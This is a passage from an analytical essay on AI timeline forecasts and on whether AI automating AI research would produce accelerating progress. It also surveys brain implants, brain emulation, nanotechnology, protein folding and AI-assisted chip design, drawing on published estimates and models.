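In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that included training. She estimated the total computing needed to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Then she estimated when developers could afford it, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Since nobody knew the total, she made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors, and averaged them, weighting each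 by how plausible she found it.

One anchor in Ajeya Cotra's forecast was the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. A commenter on her later *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* estimated this from Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10^23 operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 such lifetimes, yet neither model can do everything that an adult can.

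One commenter's explanation was that a brain learns more from each operation. Another argued that evolution had already trained the brain before birth, so counting only a lifetime's computing leaves out most of the total. The first replied that the genome is far too small to store much of what an adult knows. Moravec had noticed the same mismatch between a genome of a few billion bits and a brain of 100 billion neurons. But a small genome could still describe a very good way of learning, and finding one might take a great deal of search.

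Another anchor covered that possibility by counting the computation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, nematodes account for so much of the total that Cotra could ignore every other animal.

The anchors she relied on most combined a brain estimate with scaling laws:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

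The middle term accounts for skills that give slow feedback. A prediction of the next word can be scored at once, while a plan for a research project may take months to score. If a model runs at Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second and needs 22 trillion examples, the median figure that another commenter took from Cotra's report, training takes about 2 × 10^28 operations at one second per example. The total rises to 8 × 10^31 at an hour per example and 7 × 10^35 at a year. This one uncertain quantity can change the total by a factor of more than 30 million.

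Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. The main error was assuming that better algorithms would make training only about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas later estimates put the gain at 200 per cent, which triples efficiency each year. The anchors did not cause the error. Alexander reports that removing all of them except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

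She had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 network had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow test. But the study could also understate progress, because matching a 2012 network had become easy and few improvements were left to find. If better methods also help more at larger scales, as Gundlach's group later found, measuring progress on a small network would understate their benefits further.

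Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and a transformative model as a factor of about a trillion. He says Cotra expected effective computing to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has actually grown 10.7-fold a year. By a rough calculation that holds each rate constant, a trillionfold increase takes 21.6 years at the expected rate and 11.7 at the actual one, which moves the date for a transformative model from 2041 to 2031.

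Fast growth also makes errors in estimates of the brain's computing power less important. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error moves the forecast date by less than three years instead of 20. Part of that growth comes from rapidly rising budgets, so if spending levels off, the disagreement over the brain will matter more again.

The forecast has moved earlier several times:

- In the 2022 update, Cotra gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, thought that training on tasks with quick feedback might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.
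- In 2023, her colleague Tom Davidson allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.
- In 2025, John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Alexander observes that Crox's date matches what people in the field now expect. The match gives the date only limited support, because the newer figures and current expectations both reflect the same few years of rapid progress.

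Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. As *Bio Anchors* presents his objection, people keep publishing biological estimates that put human-level AI 30 years away, and someone will still be doing so two years before the end of the world. Moravec's record doesn't fit this pattern. In the mid-1980s he expected cheap brain-level hardware by about 2020 to 2030, and in 2004 he expected it by about 2030, so the date got closer as time passed. But Moravec's date was for the hardware, and Yudkowsky objects to the step from hardware to intelligence. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach before the existing one had time to succeed. That hasn't happened, though if current forecasts are correct, he was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra's median.

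In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. A high anchor can show when developers could afford to train a model even if training turned out to be extremely wasteful. Such a limit still assumes that computing keeps growing and that training on that scale would work.

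More recent forecasters don't base their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that uses METR's time horizons to set the effective computing needed for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers. This replaces a guess about neurons with one about how long a task such a system must be able to complete.

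## Whether machines that do research would speed up their own improvement

In "Tearing Toward the Spike", Broderick reported Yudkowsky's claim that software able to improve itself could improve faster and faster on fixed hardware. A program that rewrites its own code becomes a better programmer, which helps it find the next improvement sooner. Once somebody had written such a program, hardware forecasts such as Moore's law would hardly matter.

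The claim combines the last two steps of the hardware argument, that capable machines speed up research and that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups. The first could be true without the second. Machines might make research ten times faster, but progress could still slow again if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's intelligence explosion might not follow, either because ideas get harder to find or because the machines run short of something else they need.

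### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation based on a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

A′/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and A′/A is its growth rate. R is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort immediately raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the growth rate, and if λ is less than 1, they raise it by less because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. If β is 1, the growth rate halves when the level of the technology doubles, given the same research effort.

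As long as people do the research, R rises only when somebody pays for more of it. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more and more slowly, and keeping its growth steady takes ever more effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

With machine researchers, better software also means more research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

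A′/A = A^(λ − β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times the technology doubles when total research effort doubles. The equation is Moravec's, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

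| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |

With r at 1.2, the formula's value becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If β were 0.5 with the same r, that would take 14.9 years, so r determines whether growth accelerates but not how sharply.

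Machine researchers could cause an upheaval even if r is below 1, because they might start out much faster than people. Human researchers have been doubling the efficiency of language models about every eight months. Suppose a huge population of machines managed the first doubling in two weeks and r was 0.8. Each doubling would take longer than the one before, but ten of them would still take only about 40 weeks, compared with almost seven years at the human pace. The software would then be a thousand times more efficient. Forethought accepts that such fast progress could count as an intelligence explosion even without further acceleration.

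### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but we can estimate their ratio, r, from past growth. When a technology improves at a steady rate, the extra research each year just makes up for the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, and r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI software has been tripling each year, and that research inputs, mainly staff and computing for experiments, have been tripling too. This gives r = 1, which is on the border.

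They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency grows. The table shows what each would imply for r if research inputs triple every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 3 times | 1.0 |
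| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. Available figures show staff at the leading companies growing two to three times a year, but they don't separate researchers from other employees. If effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6.

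Other published estimates are just as wide. Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates of r between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If β is 1, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last when r is 0.4, and a sixth as long when r is 3.6.

Earlier in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns to software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate. Their analysis and Davidson and Houlden's both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and others published in 2024, so the agreement between the two analyses adds little to the evidence in those estimates.

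*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence for increasing returns. It argues that the debate relies on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments are the best way to settle it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest one such experiment, in which AI companies would give research teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, so they also propose surveying research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

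A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this was the right approach, and would rather study the tasks that machines must learn to do and whether AI systems are getting better at learning from few examples and continuing to learn on the job. The objection is reasonable, because a value for r describes what happens after machines have taken over the research and can't be used to predict whether they will be able to.

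### Three loops

Forethought describes three ways machines could improve machines. In the software loop, which matches Yudkowsky's claim, AI systems find better training methods and other improvements that work on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, they do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, so existing factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips, which then help train AI that designs better robots.

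| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy on Earth |

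The chance of acceleration rises to 75 per cent for the software and chip technology loops together and 90 per cent for all three. These figures ignore human obstacles such as regulation and war. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe the analysis behind the figures as a rough research note and warn that they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions.

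The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already gives an r of about 1. Any improvement in the robots raises r further, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

The record for chip technology looks even better, since each doubling of all research inputs has produced five doublings of computing per dollar. But those inputs included more than thinking, so machines that supplied only more thinking would gain less. Chips are also closer to their physical limits than they used to be. Forethought still expects more than one doubling of output for each doubling of input.

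Yudkowsky's claim therefore concerns the loop that Forethought considers least likely to accelerate by itself. If that loop is too weak, the other two could still produce an intelligence explosion, but growth in computing power, at the pace of Moore's law or faster, would be part of it.

The estimate that software could become a trillion times more efficient combines two figures. Forethought supposes that training the first AI as able as the best people takes 10^29 operations, while a person learns with about 10^24, so software could improve 100,000-fold by matching the brain's efficiency. It then guesses that software could become ten million times more efficient than the brain. The figure for a person corresponds to about 10^15 operations a second over 30 years. That rate is Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, so the calculation is subject to all the uncertainty about the brain's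 computing power. If software has less room to improve, the acceleration would end sooner.

Training delays would also make the start less sudden. Developers can combine many improvements in one training run, so a run of three months does not limit them to one doubling every three months. But if an idea works only in a newly trained model, the machine researchers gain nothing from it until training ends. Small adjustments to a finished model take much less time, and Forethought expects machines to look for these first. It considers an explosion within hours or days very unlikely, though some earlier writers thought it possible.

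Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means the amount made in a year at the recent rate, from better software and more computing combined.

### Whether machine researchers would run out of chips

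The estimates of r assume that more machine researchers means more research. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if hardware is fixed, more researchers must share the same supply. Whether this stops the software loop depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. With more time to think, a team might choose its experiments better, or learn from small ones what would otherwise take a large one. But if every promising idea needs a large test, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips.

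The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes, because more of one can largely make up for less of the other. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, like cars and drivers, and a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other.

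Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for software that improves itself on fixed hardware:

- If σ is above 1, growth explodes when r is above 1, as in the simple equation.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher. When labour makes up half of research effort, r must exceed 2, and when it makes up a third, r must exceed 3.
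- If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier.

In the last case, human researchers alone could already have caused an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible. If thought and computing are complements, the software loop will therefore almost certainly die out.

### Two answers from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared research computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. Computing had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. If pay rose 10 per cent relative to the price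 of computing, a company would use about 28 per cent more computing per researcher.

They then counted experiments instead of operations. A discovery made on a small model may fail on a large one, so a company might need to test it on a model close in size to its largest. Such experiments have become more expensive because the largest models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. If an operation costs half as much but the experiment takes ten times as many operations, the experiment costs five times as much. More efficient algorithms don't help, because companies also use them to improve the largest models, so the standard that an experiment has to match rises at the same rate.

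In this version, the price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. Buyers who do this usually have no good substitute for what they are buying. The estimate for σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no progress.

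The data do not decisively favour either version, though Whitfill and Wu have somewhat better data for the first. But allowing for the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if operations were the right thing to count. There are only 27 observations, from four companies, and the staff figures include people who do no research.

The figures for research computing are especially weak. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. So the number of experiments each company could run never changes in their data, though it is one of the two inputs whose relationship they are trying to measure. They admit that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

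Epoch AI later estimated that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 per cent into experiments. Whitfill and Wu had assumed that experiments used a third as much computing as final training, but by Epoch AI's estimate they used nine times as much. If the true ratio was constant, this error would not change their two estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both. The 90 per cent figure also shows how much computing OpenAI was willing to devote to experiments when it could have trained larger models instead.

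### Tasks left for people, and methods that need scale

People may be another scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how much research is possible when machines can do only part of the work but have unlimited computing. If machines can do a share α of the tasks and the tasks are complements, the most that research effort can reach is:

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

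L is the effort the same people would provide without machines, and σ now measures how well one research task can replace another. The table shows how many times larger research effort could become.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Largest increase if σ is close to 0 | Largest increase if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

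When σ is close to zero, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the result is the same as Amdahl's law for computer programs. If machines take over 90 per cent of the tasks, people can put at most ten times as much effort into the remaining tenth. When σ is 0.5, plentiful machine work on the other tasks makes up for some of the shortage of human effort.

A hundredfold increase in research effort would be enormous, but the limit still prevents self-improvement from accelerating indefinitely. Once research effort stops growing, the growth rate falls because improvements keep getting harder to find. The limit disappears only when machines can do every research task. The last few per cent of tasks could therefore matter more than all the earlier ones, especially if they include judging which problems are worth working on.

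Fixed hardware may also limit what new methods can achieve. As Gundlach's group found, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which ability, C, depends on algorithms, A, and training compute, T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in A has no effect until somebody adds more training compute. Machine researchers could keep inventing better methods, but would have to wait for more chips to benefit from them. Real algorithms are not this rigid, but to the extent that they resemble this case, Yudkowsky's claim fails even if machines are excellent researchers.

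### What AI companies have measured

By 2026, researchers had directly measured how much AI helps with AI research, though most of these measurements came from companies that sell AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect the following results.

| Measurement | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own gain in productivity from Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic |
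| Technical workers' estimates of their own gain from AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Increase in lines of code added per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Increase in the share of research computing that goes to AI coding inside the company, over six months to July 2026 | 100 times | OpenAI |

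Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for much of their computing with money from investors who expect rapid progress, so they benefit if people believe these numbers. Their staff may also have overestimated their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite an influential 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues, which found that AI systems from early that year made experienced programmers less productive. Both the surveys and the tests have since shown a clear improvement.

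Lines of code are easy to count, but AI can write long programs that do little for research. OpenAI's figure is more interesting because the company had to give up other uses of scarce chips. However, a share that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase shows that OpenAI values AI coding far more than it did before, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company's research has become.

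In tests where they work alone, models generally do better than people at making a program run faster or score higher, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours. But the models often fail at difficult debugging. Whitfill and Wu mention an early success, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. That is about three days' progress if efficiency triples every year.

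### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough. Their test is whether progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers:

r × (extra research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

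The 6.5 comes from past models and means that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. They take r to be 1, so the loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

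The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool. If researchers' productivity has risen fourfold since then, each point has added about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

At 9 per cent a point, the feedback speeds up progress but can't sustain it on its own. A 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of about 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. Chalmers described this kind of shrinking series. The feedback would more than double the effect of outside effort, but that effort would still have to keep growing for progress to continue.

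The result could easily be wrong in either direction. It treats a gain in engineers' productivity as an equal gain in research, although research also needs chips. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. They use an input's share of spending as a measure of its share in producing research. By that rule, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold. Each point would then have added about 3 per cent, far below the threshold.

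The threshold, however, depends on r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest figure listed, and research inputs have been tripling, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which would put the 9 per cent estimate above it. But inputs may also have been growing faster, as OpenAI's spending on AI coding suggests, and that would lower r.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If, for example, the first eight points had raised productivity by 20 per cent in total and the last eight had provided the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 15 per cent a point, roughly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the rate has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but that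 their model does not rule one out in the near future.

The Capabilities Index has risen steadily since September 2024, which fits this conclusion, but growth in Moravec's mixed model of people and computers would look just as ordinary until very late.

Forecasters have also disagreed. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the study's could both be right, because an AI system might build its successor no faster than people would.

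### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

Even a loop of self-improvement that sustains itself for a while may produce only a short burst of progress. Machines are likely to help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Suppose that training has two necessary stages, each using half the computing, and machines can improve only one of them. However good they become at it, the total computing can fall by at most half. Similarly, a program that already uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its speed on the same chips. Progress would speed up and then stall until machines could also improve the rest of the work.

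The improvement could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. To keep improving itself, an AI system needs to be good at finding better algorithms, but not at medicine, management or building houses. Cunningham and colleagues think that rapid progress is more likely at first in software, mathematics and other fields with answers that are easy to check. That progress might spread to other fields if, for example, the machines discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Otherwise, software could keep improving faster and faster while most of the economy changed little.

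Data may be another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as filtering text and building better practice problems. Companies can get most of the gains from filtering only once. AI systems might be able to produce new practice problems, but someone or something must be able to check the answers.

More capable AI can also relieve some of these shortages by earning money. Companies that sell better models can buy more chips, data and research staff, even if the wider economy hardly grows. Cunningham and colleagues show that feedback loops through revenue can produce an acceleration when software alone would not. They left these loops out of their calculation, partly because they expect them to be slower. A company can copy a better program onto its existing chips at once, but building a large data centre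 takes about two years.

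## Other lines of development and how they affect one another

Self-improving software was one of the seven lines of development that Broderick expected to affect one another:

- *Human-level AI*: a machine that can do whatever a human mind can.
- *Augmented brains*: people who think better because of implants or other close links with computers.
- *Uploaded minds*: software copies of particular human brains.
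- *Networked groups*: people and computers that together act like a greater mind.
- *Molecular nanotechnology*: machines that build things atom by atom.
- *Biotechnology*: changes to genes or brain tissue that might raise intelligence.
- *Self-improving software*: a program that somebody deliberately builds to rewrite itself.

More computing helps all seven lines of development, but it helps AI most, because developers use it directly to train and run their models. They also need better methods, data and ways to check answers. By late 2026 the best models could write working software and solve advanced mathematics problems, but the feedback from AI into AI research was probably still too weak to sustain itself. The other five lines are much further from producing a greater-than-human mind, and more computing would remove only some of the obstacles.

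### Implants that match a mouse

Vinge thought in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because people already have working minds to build on. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

Brain implants are the most direct form of amplification. Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded, inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. Software turns the activity of nearby neurons into cursor movements. In November 2026 the company announced that American regulators would let it begin a trial in people with the paralysing disease ALS. By then, more than 30 people had taken part in its studies. The new trial is "pivotal", meaning that it can support an application to sell the device. Silverman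 points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant.

Computing helps mainly with interpreting the signals. These drift over time, so users have to keep recalibrating the software. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings. In a post that ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces, the company said this had cut recalibration for some users from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. It also claimed a record for cursor control of 11.32 bits a second, which nobody has independently checked. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

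The best brain implant lets a person control a computer about as well as a hand on a mouse does. This is a great gain for someone who is paralysed, but it would not make anyone else more capable. To improve a person's thinking, engineers would probably also have to send information into the brain in a form it can use, which is a different problem from reading commands.

We can also use Neuralink's record of 679 bits a minute to check the two curves in Nordmann's example, a straight line and an exponential drawn through the speeds of brain-to-computer devices in 2002 and 2006. By 2026, the straight line reaches 230 bits a minute and the exponential reaches 128 million. The devices differ and may not count bits in the same way, but the straight line is too low by a factor of about three and the exponential is too high by a factor of nearly 200,000.

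Every thread implanted in the brain displaces some tissue, a surgical problem that faster chips would not solve. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible answer from biotechnology. Surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into the tissue. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals back. The patent illustrates how implants might come to depend on progress in growing tissue, though it does not show that the idea works.

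### Copying a brain

To upload a mind, researchers would need an emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines as a model that behaves like a brain because the same internal causes are at work. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

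An emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer able to run the result. Mapping has depended heavily on computing. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* quotes the biologist Gerry Rubin, who in 1971 was a graduate student at a British laboratory that had bought a large computer to trace the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. After about two years, his colleagues realized that the machine was nowhere near powerful enough, so they printed the images and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers.

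In September 2026, Rubin's institute and Google published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons. AI did most of the tracing, and people corrected its mistakes. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that programmers soon connected a simulation based on the map to the video game *Doom*. But the programmers had chosen which cells would move the player and fire the gun, so the game did not test whether the simulation behaved like a fly. The map does not include all the electrical properties of the cells or the chemistry of their signals.

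A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 500,000 times as many as the fly's nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, or about 7 per cent of the world's yearly output. The worm map dates from 1986, so the cost has halved about every five years. At that rate, the cost of a human map would fall to $1 billion in about 70 years. AI may now be lowering the cost faster, but mammals' neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and have more complicated shapes.

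Recording brain activity may be harder still. No method can yet record every signal from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. Researchers also don't know which biological details an emulation has to include. Models of the worm now reproduce some of its behaviour, but copying a particular mind would require much more.

Large groups of graphics chips have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, using greatly simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the connections between chips now limit models the size of a mammal's brain more than processing power does. The growth in operations per dollar therefore overstates progress towards uploading.

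### Groups, molecules and genes

Networks already let people solve problems together that would take one person much longer. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem. Within about six weeks, a few dozen people had found the main ideas. Computers made this possible, but the group also needed a problem it could divide up and people able to judge one another's suggestions. There is no agreed test for whether such a group has become a mind of its own. Vinge noted in 2010 that there are only a few billion people, however good the networks become, while machines have far more room to grow. If AI systems do most of the work in these groups, this line of development merges with the first.

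Molecular nanotechnology has advanced much more slowly than its supporters hoped. Computers can simulate how a proposed machine would behave, but researchers still have to find chemical reactions that put each part in place. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecule that moved along a strand, picked up amino acids one at a time and joined them in a fixed order. About 10^18 of these molecules, working in parallel, produced a few milligrams of material. Each could make only the sequence programmed into its strand. Nobody has built a general assembler, which would be able to make almost any structure, including copies of itself.

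In biotechnology, Hashemi (2026) reports in *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* that researchers have produced mice for studying brain diseases whose cortex, the brain's outer layer, grew from human-derived cells. The tissue growth is impressive, but it doesn't show that anyone can make a brain more intelligent.

Choosing embryos by their genes is closer to that aim. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that, given the genetic knowledge of the time, picking the highest-scoring of about ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points on average. Computers help find the relevant genes, but the search also requires data from very large numbers of people, and the child still takes about twenty years to grow up.

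### How biology helped AI and AI helped biology

Proteins provide the clearest case of one line of development helping another. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists had long wanted to calculate it from the amino acid sequence.

Biologists supplied the data first. Since 1971, researchers had put the protein shapes they found into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 by 2020. Cheap DNA sequencing then provided millions of sequences from related species, which contain clues about protein shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, because the protein would otherwise stop working.

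Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a neural network, AlphaFold 2, on both kinds of data. In a 2020 blind test, which withheld the known shapes from competitors, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. The organizers regarded about 90 as comparable to experimental results. Training took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, a modest amount of computing even then. The archive had taken almost fifty years to build and the network needed a new design, so computing was probably easier to obtain than either the data or the design.

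By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists use them to interpret experiments and design new proteins, and researchers can train later models on the results. But this feedback stays mostly within biology. Knowing a protein's shape doesn't make chips faster or AI research easier, and a drug company that finds a promising molecule sooner still has to test it on patients for years.

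### How AI helps to design its own chips

AI can also help design the chips it runs on. A chip designer has to arrange large blocks of circuitry so that the wires between them are short and not crowded together. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a program trained to do this by reinforcement learning. It placed the blocks one at a time and received a reward based on the wire length and crowding of the finished layout. They said that in under six hours it matched or improved on layouts that took human experts months.

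Google used the program's layouts in new versions of the chips it uses to train its AI models. Better models might then help design the next chips, which is the chip technology loop that Forethought describes. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve system also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers put the simplified version into a forthcoming chip.

Researchers dispute how much the layout program helped. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2023 that an older method often did as well or better. Google replied that Kahng's team had not trained the program on other chips beforehand and had given it much less computing power. Since Google's chip designs are private, outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison exactly.

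Even a perfect layout program would have a limited effect by itself. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months from first plans to delivery, of which layout takes two. If layout took no time, new generations would arrive only about 9 per cent faster. For a much larger gain, AI would also have to shorten checking and manufacturing, which make up most of the delay.

### A test with ten million patents

People remember the cases in which one technology helped another, so a fair test must also include the cases in which it didn't. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) asked whether a technological field grows faster when the fields it cites are growing fast. They divided 9.83 million American patents from 1836 to 2017 into about 650 fields and used the patents' citations of earlier patents to measure how much each field draws on the others.

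It does, and the relationship is stronger over ten years than over one. When they redirected the citations at random, 1,000 times over, the correlation almost disappeared. In the long run, their model reduces to:

g = a + β × G

Here g is the growth rate of patents in a field, a is the part that comes from growth in the field's own research effort, and G is the average growth rate of the fields it draws on, including itself. The estimated value of β was 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten.

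If research effort grows equally in every field, g and G are the same, so:

g = a/(1 − β)

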